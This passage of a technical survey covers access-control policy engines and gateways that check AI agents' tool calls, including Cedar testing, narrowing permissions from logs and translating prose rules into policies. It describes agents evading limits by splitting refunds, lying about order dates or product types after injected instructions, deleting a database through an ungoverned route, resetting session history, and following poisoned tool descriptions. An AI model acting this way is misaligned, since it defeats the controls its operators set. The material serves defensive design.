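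The proofs apply to the model, so the engineers still had to check that the Rust code behaves the same way. They used differential random testing. A program generates millions of random policies, sets of data and requests, and gives each combination to both versions. If the answers differ, at least one version has a bug. For parts of the Rust code with no model, such as the parser, the engineers tested general properties instead. One such property is that printing a policy and reading it back in should produce the same policy. They ran each test for six hours a day and had found 21 bugs by 2024:

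| What the engineers tested | Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| The engine makes the same decision as the model | Differential | 6 |
| The validator gives the same result as the model | Differential | 4 |
| Printing a policy and reading it back leaves it unchanged | Property | 6 |
| Tidying a policy's layout leaves it unchanged | Property | 2 |
| Policies that pass validation cause no type errors | Property | 3 |

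In one case, the Rust code accepted network addresses containing octal (base-eight) numbers, which the model rejected. Such addresses are risky because some programs read 010.0.0.1 as 10.0.0.1 and others as 8.0.0.1. In another case, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. The code and the model also measured the length of text differently, since there are several reasonable ways to do it. The engineers eventually removed the length feature because it confused users.

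Random testing works only if the random inputs are realistic. If the program generated policies and data independently, most policies would refer to things that did not exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the code for handling errors. The engineers therefore generate a description of the data first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests about that data. These tests reached every line of code, but 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were still just "true" or "false". A new generator cut this to 9.7%. The changes cited in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) suggest that Cedar's developers were still adjusting their generators in 2026.

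Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. In the most worrying one, the Rust code wrongly implemented `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, and the tests never generated an input that exposed the mistake. Others involved malformed policies, which the generator could not produce, or functions the tests left out. The engineers have fixed all nine.

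### Narrowing a policy from request logs

Tests and comparisons help a team avoid granting new access by mistake, but they don't remove excess permissions already in a policy. Kazdagli and colleagues point out that policies tend to get broader as employees change teams and companies add services, because administrators rarely remove old permissions. One response is to remove permissions that the logs show nobody is using. McPeak's *Automatic Least Privilege in AWS* describes how Netflix's security team does this automatically for its AWS policies.

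The main difficulty is deciding how far to generalise from the log. A policy that allowed only the exact requests in the log would fail as soon as someone saved a file under a new name. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, address this with a tool called IAM-PolicyRefiner, which makes only small changes to the wording of the existing policy. Let $R$ be the requests in the log, $P$ the original policy and $G(P)$ all the requests that $P$ allows. The tool looks for a policy $P^*$ such that

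$$R \subseteq G(P^*) \subseteq G(P)$$

and no other policy within its permitted changes meets this condition while allowing less. The new policy must allow everything in the log and nothing that the old policy denied.

In their example, an instructor called Emma sets up storage for a course before she knows which folders it will use. One statement in her policy lets teaching assistants perform any action that starts with `s3:Put` on any file in the bucket `plclass`. She then holds practice sessions, and the log shows two uploads under this statement:

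- `s3:PutObject` on `plclass/fall/grade/h1/luke.doc`
- `s3:PutObject` on `plclass/fall/grade/t1/jane.doc`

The tool narrows the statement one field at a time. Both requests use the action `s3:PutObject`, so it replaces `s3:Put*` with that action. Both file names start with `plclass/fall/grade/`, so it replaces `plclass/*` with `plclass/fall/grade/*`. Teaching assistants can still upload grades for other students but can no longer overwrite the students' own submissions, which are in a different folder. The tool narrows network addresses the same way. Three requests to the encryption service came from addresses that share only their first 16 bits, so the new policy allows all addresses that start with those 16 bits.

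The tool can process requests in any order, or in parallel, and reach the same result, as long as there is always a single tightest pattern. Some sets of values don't have one. For example, both `aa*` and `*aa` fit the values "aa" and "aaa", and neither is tighter than the other. D'Antoni and colleagues therefore limit the kinds of pattern the tool may use. The tool changes statements that allow access and leaves deny statements as they are.

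They tested it on 11 real roles from four AWS accounts that belonged to colleagues, using three months of logs from 2023 with about 65,000 to 322,000 requests per role. On average, the tool removed 76% of the permitted actions and narrowed or removed 88% of the resource entries. It cut one role from 235 actions to two. The tool processed each role in less than six seconds on a machine with 96 processors, and a separate AWS tool confirmed that every new policy allowed no more than the old one.

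To see whether the new policies were too strict, the researchers narrowed each one using only the first part of its log. With the first 5%, the policies for six roles already allowed every request in the log. Another role's policy, based on the first 10%, allowed only 62% of requests. In the roles that needed more data, the early requests mostly involved setting up resources that the application later deleted or stopped using. With the first half of the log, all 11 policies allowed every request. This is a good result, but a test on three months of logs is weak evidence of how the policies would handle a task that happens once a year.

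D'Antoni and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting from a list of unused actions and adding a deny statement to cover them. At first the tool produced a statement that denied everything, because the unused actions came from different AWS services, their names had no common beginning, and `*` was the only single pattern that matched them all. The researchers solved this by letting the tool list several patterns. The revised version removed 57% of actions on average across six roles.

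### Learning a missing condition

IAM-PolicyRefiner can tighten conditions already in a policy but cannot add a new kind of condition. Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter*, describe a tool that can do this for policies written in Cedar. In their example, a conference lets every member of its programme committee read every paper. The organisers then divide papers and reviewers into subject areas but forget to update the rule. In the log, reviewers open papers only in their own area. Restricter finds the condition that the reviewer's area must match the paper's, which allows every request in the log and blocks at least one request that is not in it.

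The researchers tested Restricter on artificial logs for two applications, after deliberately loosening some of the rules. In a classroom system, it restored all the missing conditions and added some harmless ones. In a conference system, it restored two of the five loosened rules exactly and removed part of the excess access from the other three. It made more mistakes when the logs were sparse, because it had less evidence to distinguish forbidden access from permitted access that people hadn't used yet. The researchers therefore intend the tool to propose conditions for an administrator to check. The conditions are short enough for the administrator to judge whether "the areas must match" is the real rule or a coincidence.

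Both tools treat every request in the log as legitimate. If an intruder or a careless employee used an excess permission while the log was being recorded, the narrowed policy will keep it. The Restricter paper mentions an extension that lets the new policy deny some of the logged requests.

### Narrowing from code

Another way to narrow a policy is to work out the needed permissions from the program's code, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta did with PrivLess. *ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that analyses the code of small cloud functions in a similar way and adds a check while they run. The tool follows variables through the code to determine which bucket or database each call uses, then writes a policy for AWS, Google Cloud or Azure.

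A language model then rewrites the function to include a list of allowed calls and a check before each call. The check blocks any call not on the list, even if an administrator has since broadened the function's policy. In a demonstration, function A needed only its own database but had permission to start any other function. An attacker used it to start function B, which wrote false data into a second database. With ALPS in place, the call to function B failed.

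Shin and colleagues report that ALPS produced a policy at the finest level of detail for 94.8% of 8,322 functions, although their counts for individual platforms add up to 96.0%. They did not compare each policy with what the function needed, so neither figure measures how often the policies were correct. They also judged the model's rewritten code by how closely its text resembled reference code, which doesn't establish that the checks in it work. Those checks added an average of 3.9 to 7.2 milliseconds per run, depending on the platform. Unlike a cloud provider's own policy engine, the checks run inside the function, so an attacker who could run new code there might be able to bypass them.

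ALPS mostly failed on functions that choose a resource while running, for example from a user's input. Their code doesn't contain the name of the resource, so ALPS could grant access only to the whole service.

### How much an unused permission proves

Logs can miss actions that are rare but legitimate, and simple statistics show how rare. Suppose a program needs a certain permission in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs in a row do not use it is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no use, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

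$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A program that has not used a permission in 300 runs may still need it in up to 1% of runs. If it does need the permission in 1% of runs and the permission is removed, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the next 300 runs will fail. A program that runs every night and closes the accounts once a year needs its special permission in only 0.27% of runs, so 300 nights without use do not show that the permission can be removed safely.

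The number of runs is also much smaller than the number of requests. A log with 300,000 requests may come from the same few jobs repeated thousands of times, and repeating one job gives no evidence about another. *ACSAC19 Slides* (2024) distinguish the observation period, when the log is collected, from the operation period, when the new policy applies. The bound holds only if the program behaves the same way in both.

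Removing many permissions at once also creates a problem, because small risks add up. Suppose a program has 100 rarely used permissions and needs each in 0.5% of runs. After 300 runs, about 22 of them will have gone unused by chance. Removing those 22 would make roughly one run in ten fail, even though the bound for each permission was only 1%.

The team can avoid this by testing the narrowed policy on new runs. It fixes the policy first and then runs it in log-only mode. If the policy would have blocked no requests in 300 new runs, the 3/n bound applies to the policy as a whole, and the policy would interrupt at most about 1% of similar runs. The original log cannot provide this evidence because the tool chose the policy to fit that log.

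### What carries over to agents

Unit tests and comparisons work on an agent's policy just as they do on a cloud policy, as the discount example shows. Code analysis partly works too. The agent's tools are ordinary programs, so PrivLess or ALPS could narrow the cloud permissions each tool holds. But the model usually chooses a tool's arguments while the agent is running, and in that case ALPS can grant access only to a whole service.

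Narrowing permissions from logs is harder to transfer to agents because the 3/n bound assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and an agent's tasks can change from one day to the next. A customer service agent might handle 300 requests without issuing a refund, then need to issue dozens after the shop sells a faulty product. A new model can also change the agent's behaviour even if the tasks stay the same. In the tool study by Yang and colleagues, some models chose needlessly powerful tools far more often than others, so logs from one model are a poor guide to the next. It would be prudent to restart the count of runs after a change of model, tools or main instructions.

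Narrowing a policy from an agent's log can also produce the wrong permissions. IAM-PolicyRefiner must keep every permission that appears in the log, so it would keep access to the administrator's tool that an agent in that study used to enrol a student. It also generalises from common beginnings, which works better for cloud resources, whose names follow a folder structure, than for arguments such as email addresses. If an agent has written to anna@example.com and anton@example.com, a rule based on their common beginning, "an", would allow mail to Andrew and block mail to Bob.

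Narrowing permissions is still worth trying, because a hidden instruction can make an agent use an unused permission at any moment. If the team removes a permission that the agent later needs, the agent can report the problem and a person can restore access. The harm from such an interruption depends on the job, so a team might remove an unused permission to delete databases after a few dozen runs but keep one to read a public calendar.

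Teams can also test a new policy on recorded tool calls. AWS's gateway builds each request from the user's identity, the tool's name, the gateway and the call's arguments. With a record of these, a team can check how a different policy would have decided the same call, without repeating the action. In AWS's example, a policy permits refunds below $500, and an agent calls the tool to refund $450. If a shop with this policy considered lowering the limit to $400, a replay would show that the new policy would deny the call. Replaying a month of calls would show how many customers the change would have affected, if the shop also kept any other data the policy uses, such as each customer's status at the time.

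Replays and log-only gateways show the first call that the new policy would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next. This limitation matters more for agents than for ordinary programs. In the recording, the $450 refund succeeded and the agent moved on. If the policy had blocked it, the agent might have asked a supervisor, told the customer that the refund was impossible, or issued two refunds of $225, each of which the new policy allows. To find out, the team has to enforce the policy and let the agent run, preferably in a copy of the system where refunds move no money.

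## Checking an agent's tool calls at a gateway

AWS's AgentCore Policy applies cloud access policy to agents more directly than anything else so far. Its gateway intercepts each tool call and compares it with policies written in Cedar, the authorization language whose testing Disselkoen and colleagues described. AWS released it to all customers on March 3, 2026, in thirteen regions, according to the company's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Most published claims about it come from AWS, which sells it, but outsiders can check some of them because Cedar is open source.

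### One refund, step by step

In the $450 refund example from AWS, the gateway receives a tool call for order 12345 and a signed token. The token, called a JSON Web Token (JWT), contains claims about the user, such as a user ID and a role. The gateway combines the two into a Cedar request:

| Part of the request | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | `user-123`, with the username `refund-agent` and the role `admin` | Signed token |
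| Action | `process_refund` | Tool call |
| Resource | The refund gateway | Gateway |
| Context | Order 12345, amount 450 | Tool call |

The policy permits `process_refund` on this gateway if the username is `refund-agent` and the amount is below 500. Both conditions hold and no rule forbids the call, so the gateway passes it to the refund tool.

If the agent asks for $600 instead, no rule permits the call, so the gateway returns a tool result marked as an error. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* includes a sample error message stating that no policy applies and that the gateway denied the request by default. The model can then tell the user about the limit or look for another way to do the job.

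The resource in this request is the gateway, whereas in a request to S3 it would be the file. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the rules cannot define new types of resource, such as orders, so a rule cannot look up who placed order 12345. If the refund tool also took a customer number, a rule could require that number to match one in the token. Otherwise the tool has to check who owns the order.

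### Blocked calls and hidden tools

An engine with no policies denies everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains, so a team has to permit each tool before an agent can use it. But a single rule that permits every principal to take every action would remove this protection, just as a bare `*` does in a cloud policy.

The gateway also hides some tools. When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway knows who is asking but not what arguments a later call will contain. It uses partial evaluation, which means working out as much of each rule as the known facts allow. It lists tool $t$ for principal $p$ if some arguments $x$ would make the call acceptable:

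$$\text{listed}(p,t) \iff \exists x:\ \text{allowed}(p,t,x)$$

With the refund policy above, the results are:

| Username in the token | Refund | Is the tool listed? | Result of a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund-agent` | $450 | Yes | Allow |
| `refund-agent` | $600 | Yes | Deny |
| Any other | Any amount | No | Deny |

Hiding a tool mainly keeps a model from wasting attempts on calls the gateway would deny. AWS overstates the benefit when it argues that hiding a tool eliminates a class of risk because a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know about. A model could guess the tool's name or read it in an injected instruction, and the call would fail only because the gateway checks every call separately. Hiding tools also would not have stopped the agents in the study by Yang and colleagues from choosing needlessly powerful tools, unless someone had first written a policy that always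 denied those tools.

### What Cedar leaves out

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains the Cedar language through a to-do list application called TinyTodo. One rule permits users to do anything with a list they own. Another forbids interns from creating lists, and this overrides a rule that lets everyone create them. Cedar rules have much the same parts as the statements in an AWS policy.

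A schema describes the data that rules may refer to, and Cedar's validator checks policies against it. TinyTodo's schema, for example, gives each list an owner and a group of readers. AgentCore generates its schema from the tools' definitions. Each tool becomes an action and each argument gets a type, so the validator would reject a rule that compared a refund amount with text.

Cedar has no general loops, and its rules cannot store or change data, so the engine always reaches a decision. Evaluation time usually grows in proportion to the size of the input, and at worst with the square of that size.

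These omissions also make it possible to analyse policies with a solver. Without loops, each rule translates into a formula of fixed size. Because rules keep no record of earlier requests, the solver can analyse each request separately. The types restrict the possible values, which rules out cases such as an order whose quantity is a word.

Groups were harder to handle, because one group can belong to another. For example, a condition that team A is in team B and team B is in team A can never be true in Cedar, which does not allow circular membership. Without a constraint that rules out such cycles, the solver could report a problem that cannot occur. Cutler and colleagues add this constraint only for the groups and other entities that the policy refers to, because a formula about all possible groups can make the solver run forever. In this example, the solver needs only the constraint that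 teams A and B cannot contain each other.

The resulting translation has three properties:

- It is sound, so if the solver proves that two policies are equivalent, no valid request can get different answers from them.
- It is complete, so if the solver finds a difference, a valid request really does produce it.
- It is decidable, so a suitable solver always reaches an answer eventually, although it may still exceed a time limit.

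As of 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved soundness and completeness on paper but were still working on computer-checked proofs. When AWS released Cedar Analysis as open source, it reported that it had finished those proofs in Lean.

Cutler and colleagues measured the speed of the analysis by rewriting the policies of three sample applications. They split rules that listed several actions into one rule per action, then had the solver check whether any decision had changed. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They also tested a faulty version in which the original rule covered a sub-action that the split rules did not, and the solver took slightly longer to find the difference. The applications were small, so the times don't show how the analysis would perform on a company's full set of policies.

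### Cedar and Rego

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, can express more than Cedar. Suppose an agent may send email only to addresses that end in `@example.com`, and its email tool accepts a list of recipients. A Rego rule can check every address in the list. Cedar can match one address against the pattern `*@example.com`, or check whether a list contains particular addresses, but the grammar that Cutler and colleagues give has no way to apply a pattern to each item in a list. A team using Cedar could have the tool accept one recipient per call, or check the addresses in the tool's own code.

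| | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Permit and forbid | Built in | Authors define their own |
| Membership through nested groups | Built in | Authors write it or use a library function |
| A pattern applied to every item in a list | No | Yes |
| Worst-case running time | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Can a program always decide whether two policies are equivalent? | Yes | No |

The last row follows from Rego's origins in Datalog, a database query language whose rules can refer to themselves. No program can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they always give the same results. So nobody can build a tool that makes this comparison for all Rego policies, as Cedar's tool does for all valid Cedar policies. A tool could still compare simple Rego policies, and teams can test any Rego policy on sample requests.

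Cutler and colleagues also measured how long each engine took to decide a request. They included OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships between users and resources. In a document-sharing application modelled on Google Drive, the median times in microseconds were:

| Number each of users, groups, documents and folders | Cedar | OpenFGA | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 89 | 76 |
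| 50 | 5 | 219 | 676 |

Across three applications, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego and 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, and all three applications depend on nested groups, which suits Cedar. They write that Rego scales much better if the application computes group membership in advance. The difference hardly matters for an agent, because Rego's median is slower but still under a millisecond, and a language model usually takes far longer than that to produce the call. The stronger reason to choose Cedar is that a solver can prove properties of its policies.

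### Two errors the solver finds

In one of AWS's examples, a shop wants customers in its Gold and Platinum tiers to get refunds of up to $1,000. The author writes "and" where the rule needs "or". Let $t$ be the customer's tier and $r$ the refund in dollars. The rule permits a request if

$$(t = \text{Gold}) \land (t = \text{Platinum}) \land (r \le 1000)$$

A customer has only one tier, so the solver proves that no request can satisfy the formula. Because the gateway blocks calls by default, this mistake would stop refunds that should go through. A related but more dangerous mistake appears in a discount rule AWS describes, which applies if the order has at least 100 items, has fewer than 100 items, or comes from a Platinum customer. The first two conditions cover every order, so everyone gets the discount, even though the mention of Platinum customers makes the rule look restricted.

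In another example, each rule makes sense separately but the two conflict. One permits Gold customers to get refunds below $100. The other forbids Gold and Platinum customers from getting refunds below $500:

$$\text{permit} = (t = \text{Gold}) \land (r < 100)$$

$$\text{forbid} = (t = \text{Gold} \lor t = \text{Platinum}) \land (r < 500)$$

The permit rule has an effect only if some request matches it without matching the forbid rule. Such a request would need a refund both below $100 and at least $500, which is impossible, so the shop has blocked all its Gold refunds. Perhaps whoever wrote the second rule meant to forbid refunds above $500 and reversed the comparison sign.

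When a customer attaches policies to a gateway, AWS analyses the whole set. If it finds an error, it rejects the change and describes the problem. It runs similar checks on policies that a model translates into Cedar from customers' plain-language descriptions.

The conflict check reports only permit rules that have no effect at all. If the shop permitted Gold refunds below $600, the forbid rule would block those below $500, but the check would not report a conflict because refunds from $500 to $599 would still be permitted. Reporting every overlap would be impractical, because a forbid rule normally exists to make an exception to a permit rule. To find the partial conflict, the shop could test a $50 refund or compare the policies before and after adding the forbid rule.

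### Values the model writes

The customer's tier comes from the signed token. The model cannot change it without invalidating the signature, which AWS verifies when a user's request reaches the service that runs the agent. The model writes the amount and the product types in the tool call, so an injected instruction or a mistake can change them.

A limit on the amount still works, because the amount determines what the tool does. If the refund tool pays exactly what the call specifies, a rule that permits only amounts below $500 guarantees that no single call through the gateway can pay $500 or more, whatever the model's reasons for choosing the amount.

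Other arguments only describe the situation, and the description may be false. AWS's discount rule excludes limited-edition products, but the product types it checks come from the tool call. If a model leaves out "limited edition", the rule allows the discount, and a tool that doesn't check the product types itself will apply it. AWS also gives a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and concludes that the gateway will deny any such refund. But the order date is also an argument, so if a model gave yesterday's date for a year-old order, the rule would not block the refund.

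A shop can close this gap by having the tool use the order number to look up the date and product types. The tool would then check those details, and the gateway would limit the amount.

Signed claims establish whose authority the agent is using but not whether that person wanted the refund, so the confused deputy problem remains.

### Rules about earlier calls

A standard Cedar rule applies only to the current request, so a $400 refund limit would not stop an agent from issuing two refunds of $225. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (August 2026) describes Dogwood, a new language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds conditions about what the agent has already done.

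In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came within the previous hour. Dogwood rules can also count calls or add up amounts. For example, a shop could cap total refunds at $400 per session, and the gateway would refuse a second $225 refund because it would bring the total to $450.

The history belongs to a session, and the caller chooses the session's ID. An agent that starts a new session therefore starts with an empty history. A shop that relies on such a cap should have the orchestrator set the ID, so that the model can't choose it. A condition can cover at most 24 hours, so a monthly limit has to be enforced elsewhere, such as in the refund system.

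Adding history also brings back some of what Cedar's designers left out to make analysis easier. The proofs behind Cedar Analysis cover decisions about single requests, so they don't establish, for example, whether any series of calls could pay out more than $400.

### What the gateway cannot control

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent its command directly to the hosting company, so a gateway in front of its official tools would not have received it. Google's gateway has the same limitation, since Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* says the gateway handles outbound requests from agents configured to use it. Teams that use a gateway therefore also need to block other network routes and keep usable credentials out of the agent's reach.

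MCP servers can offer tools, resources (data for an agent to read) and prompts (ready-made instructions). According to AWS, its gateway applies policies only to tools and always allows requests for resources and prompts. If a company exposes customer records as an MCP resource, a rule that forbids the tool for reading customer records will not stop an agent from reading them through the resource.

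The gateway also relies on tools to do what their definitions suggest. If a tool called `read_calendar` also sends the calendar to an outsider, the gateway still allows the call because the policy permits reading a calendar. The validator can confirm that a rule refers to a real tool and uses its arguments correctly, but it cannot inspect the tool's code. Tool descriptions can also mislead the model. Microsoft describes tool poisoning, in which the operator of a malicious server hides instructions in a tool's description and the model follows them, which might lead it to make other calls that the policy permits.

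Finally, a tool's own credentials may be too broad. Suppose a tool answers sales questions by querying a database, and its database account can read every table. A Cedar rule can control who calls the tool, but a fault in the tool could still expose all the data. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a design in which the tool receives a token limited to one customer organization, and the database service then restricts each user to certain rows and columns. Even if a Cedar rule permits a call by mistake, the user gets only the data that the database allows.

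AWS announced separate identities for agents on December 1, 2026, which should make it easier to give each agent its own permissions. But KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent running under a broad role can do anything that role allows, regardless of the agent's identity.

### Gateways from Google and Microsoft

Google's Agent Gateway also uses allow and deny rules, and a deny rule overrides an allow rule. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* gives the example of a support agent that may read support tickets but not change or delete database records. The principal in these rules is the agent, which proves its identity with a certificate, whereas the principal in AgentCore's refund example is the user in the token. Google's approach makes it easier to give different permissions to two agents that work for the same person.

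However, Google's rules can test much less of each call. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* lists attributes including the server, the tool's name and labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but not the tool's arguments. An administrator can block the refund tool but cannot use these rules to limit refunds to $500. A rule based on the labels also depends on the tool's developer labelling it honestly and correctly. Google offers a second kind of policy, written in ordinary language, for checking whether a call fits the user's intent and the company's rules.

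Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit as a preview. The toolkit checks each tool call against rules written in Rego, Cedar or a simpler format. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and inspects what tools return, which addresses some problems that rules on calls alone would miss. In April 2026, Microsoft wrote that the toolkit could not yet detect a harmful sequence of calls when each call was permitted on its own.

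A newer part of the toolkit, the Agent Control Specification, provides for checks at eight points, including before and after each call to the model or a tool. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service. Posting a meeting summary is fine, but posting becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule can take this into account, but it depends on the software running the agent to supply a complete record of what the agent has read. AWS's engine keeps its own record of earlier calls.

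| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rules test a tool's arguments? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can rules use earlier calls? | Yes, within a session | Not among the listed attributes | Yes, if the agent's software supplies them |

Microsoft also tested an agent without such a check, giving it 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, with only written safety instructions to protect it. Microsoft reports a violation rate of 26.67% and describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45. This small internal test supports the case for enforcing rules outside the model, but it doesn't measure how many of those violations a gateway would have prevented or how much legitimate work the gateway would have blocked.

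AWS makes a broader claim for Greenlight, a service it released in preview on December 1, 2026. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers can use mathematical reasoning to verify that their agents will never break the customers' rules. KBY Technologies cautions that "deterministic" describes how the service enforces rules, not whether the rules are right.

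## Turning written instructions into formal rules

A gateway enforces whatever rule it receives, so someone still has to get the rule right. Many organizations already have their rules in prose, such as a refund policy or a compliance manual, and language models can now translate these into formal policies. A model drafts a policy, a verifier checks it for errors, and the model revises the draft using the error messages. The verifier catches many mistakes, but it can only compare formal statements with each other, so it can't confirm that the policy matches what its author intended.

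### How AgentCore drafts a policy

AWS has offered this way of writing rules since it released AgentCore Policy. An administrator describes in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions, and a model translates the description into Cedar. According to AWS, Cedar's validator then checks the draft against the tools' schema, and a solver looks for rules that allow everything, block everything or have a condition that can never be met. The model uses the errors to correct the draft.

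Suppose the instruction limits refunds to $500 or less. The model might write any of these conditions:

| Condition in the draft | Passes the schema check? | Passes the solver check? | Matches the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount <= "500"` | No | Not reached | No |
| `amount < 500 && amount > 500` | Yes | No | No |
| `amount < 500` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `amount <= 500` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The validator rejects the comparison between a number and text, and the solver rejects the rule that requires an amount to be both below and above 500. Neither flags `amount < 500`, although that rule blocks a refund of exactly $500.

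AWS's documentation contains this mistake. As of April 2026, *Understanding Cedar policies* stated the requirement as "Refunds are limited to $500 or less" but followed it with a rule that required an amount below 500. The next sentence correctly described the rule as "less than $500". AWS doesn't say a model wrote the rule, and a person may well have written it. A comment in AWS sample code accurately describes a nearly identical rule as covering refunds "under $500".

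### What a solver can settle

It is easy to confuse whether a policy is well formed, whether it satisfies a stated property, and whether that property matches what the author meant. The validator can check the first. For Cedar, a solver can check the second once someone has written the property as a formula. No tool can prove the third, because the meaning is in the text and in the author's head.

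Let $a$ be the refund in whole dollars, and suppose a colleague reads the text and writes the property $a \le 500$ without looking at the rule. The solver searches for a refund that the property allows and the rule refuses:

$$(a \le 500) \land \neg(a < 500) \iff a = 500$$

The solver finds the $500 refund immediately. But if the same model writes both the rule and the property, it may misread the text the same way twice. Both formulas are then $a < 500$, and the solver correctly proves them equivalent, but the shop still refuses the customer's $500 refund.

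AWS's built-in checks don't need the author to supply a property, because they look for faults that would be suspicious in any policy. AWS's *list-policy-generation-assets* lists the possible findings for a draft: valid, invalid, impossible to translate, allows all actions, allows none, denies all, or denies none. None of the warnings covers a wrong threshold, so a mistaken `amount < 500` would presumably come back as valid.

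The same checks can miss a more dangerous error. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, describe a company where finance managers can pay an invoice only during business hours, and only once it is approved unless they are working on the corporate network. A natural way to write this is one rule for approved invoices during business hours and another for requests from the corporate network. Let $m$ mean that the user is a finance manager, $h$ that it is business hours, $i$ that the invoice is approved and $n$ that the request comes from the corporate network:

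$$\text{intended} = m \land h \land (i \lor n) \qquad \text{draft} = (m \land h \land i) \lor (m \land n)$$

The draft also allows every request that satisfies $m \land n \land \neg h$, so a manager in the office can issue payments at midnight. The policy is valid, does not allow everything, and contains no impossible condition, so a solver finds the fault only if someone has stated that nobody may issue payments outside business hours.

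Even the English sentence is ambiguous, since "unless" could apply to the business hours as well as the approval. Zhou and colleagues resolve this in the longer version of the requirement by stating that every request outside business hours must fail.

### What the prose leaves open

AWS has since extended its authoring service to Dogwood, the language that adds conditions about earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through the written rules of a bank whose agent handles refunds and transfers. The service splits the document into separate rules, sets aside those it cannot enforce, translates the rest and validates the results. Here "$2,500 or less" correctly becomes `amount <= 2500`. But if the refund tool measured amounts in cents, the same rule would block refunds above $25.

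One of the bank's rules blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The text doesn't specify whether failed attempts count. The model's translation counts every attempt, which AWS calls the safer reading for a cap. But if an agent asks for $60,000 by mistake, the gateway refuses that transfer and then every other transfer, even one for $1, in that session for the next 12 hours.

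The word "only" also causes trouble. The bank permits refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500, and the model writes this as a single permit rule with both conditions. That works as long as no other rule permits refunds. But any matching permit is enough in Cedar and Dogwood, so if the bank later adds a rule that lets branch managers issue refunds, neither limit will apply to them. A forbid rule would keep the limits in place. The bank's sentence doesn't make clear whether the limits should apply to all refunds or just those permitted by this rule, so someone has to decide which the bank meant.

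Some instructions cannot become rules. AWS gives the example of a requirement to act in the customer's best financial interest, which doesn't identify any action to allow or deny. Others, such as a ban on wire transfers at weekends, are precise, but the policy language can't express them. AWS filters out both kinds before translation because a forced translation could pass every check and still enforce something different from the instruction. It returns them as a list to the person who wrote them, who has to find another control for each.

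### Rules for a medical agent

The first of three 2026 studies has the loosest definition of a correct policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a drafting loop with two kinds of critic. Gemini 3 Pro writes Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and any policy documents. The first critic, ordinary software, checks the syntax and schema and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. The second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checks whether the rules reflect the original text. A policy counts as finished when it passes both critics, and the study has no independent reference policy to compare it with.

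Mondl and colleagues tested the loop on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in which agents read and update medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier used GPT-5.2 to draft an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark and had written code by hand to enforce 23 of its rules. Mondl's team translated the same policy into Cedar and replayed recorded runs to see which runs the Cedar rules would have blocked. Claude Opus 4.7 also added rules taken from the code of Hong's tool server. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired, 15 came from the policy text and 14 from the server code.

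The new rules blocked all 99 adversarial runs in which an agent tried to change a record. On ordinary tasks, they also blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to make a change, and 178 of the 641 in which it didn't. A single rule against all changes would have blocked every attempt to make one, in both adversarial and ordinary runs.

Two rules fired 416 times each, more than any others. One requires the agent to restate the patient's details before a change, and the other requires confirmation. The recorded agents may have had nobody to confirm with, in which case the rules could match the policy and still make the agent useless for updating records. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not how much work the agent could still do, and they warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict.

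They also write that their block rate was consistently higher than the violation rate Hong's team found. That is true for agents with structured tools, but for agents that sent raw web requests the block rate was lower, at 30.3% against 39.0% on ordinary tasks. The two rates count breaches of different sets of rules, so neither shows how many of the blocks were correct.

### Checking a draft against approved limits

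*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness more strictly. Its system establishes what a policy must and must not allow before a model writes the policy. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo.

For each kind of request $q$, such as users downloading tracks, let $P_q$ be the requests that the finished policy allows. AutoCedar sets a floor $L_q$, the requests that the policy has to allow, and a ceiling $U_q$, the most that it may allow. The policy passes if

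$$L_q \subseteq P_q \subseteq U_q$$

If the written instructions list every way to get access, the least access the policy must allow is also the most it may allow. If they leave some cases open, the policy may either allow or deny access in those cases.

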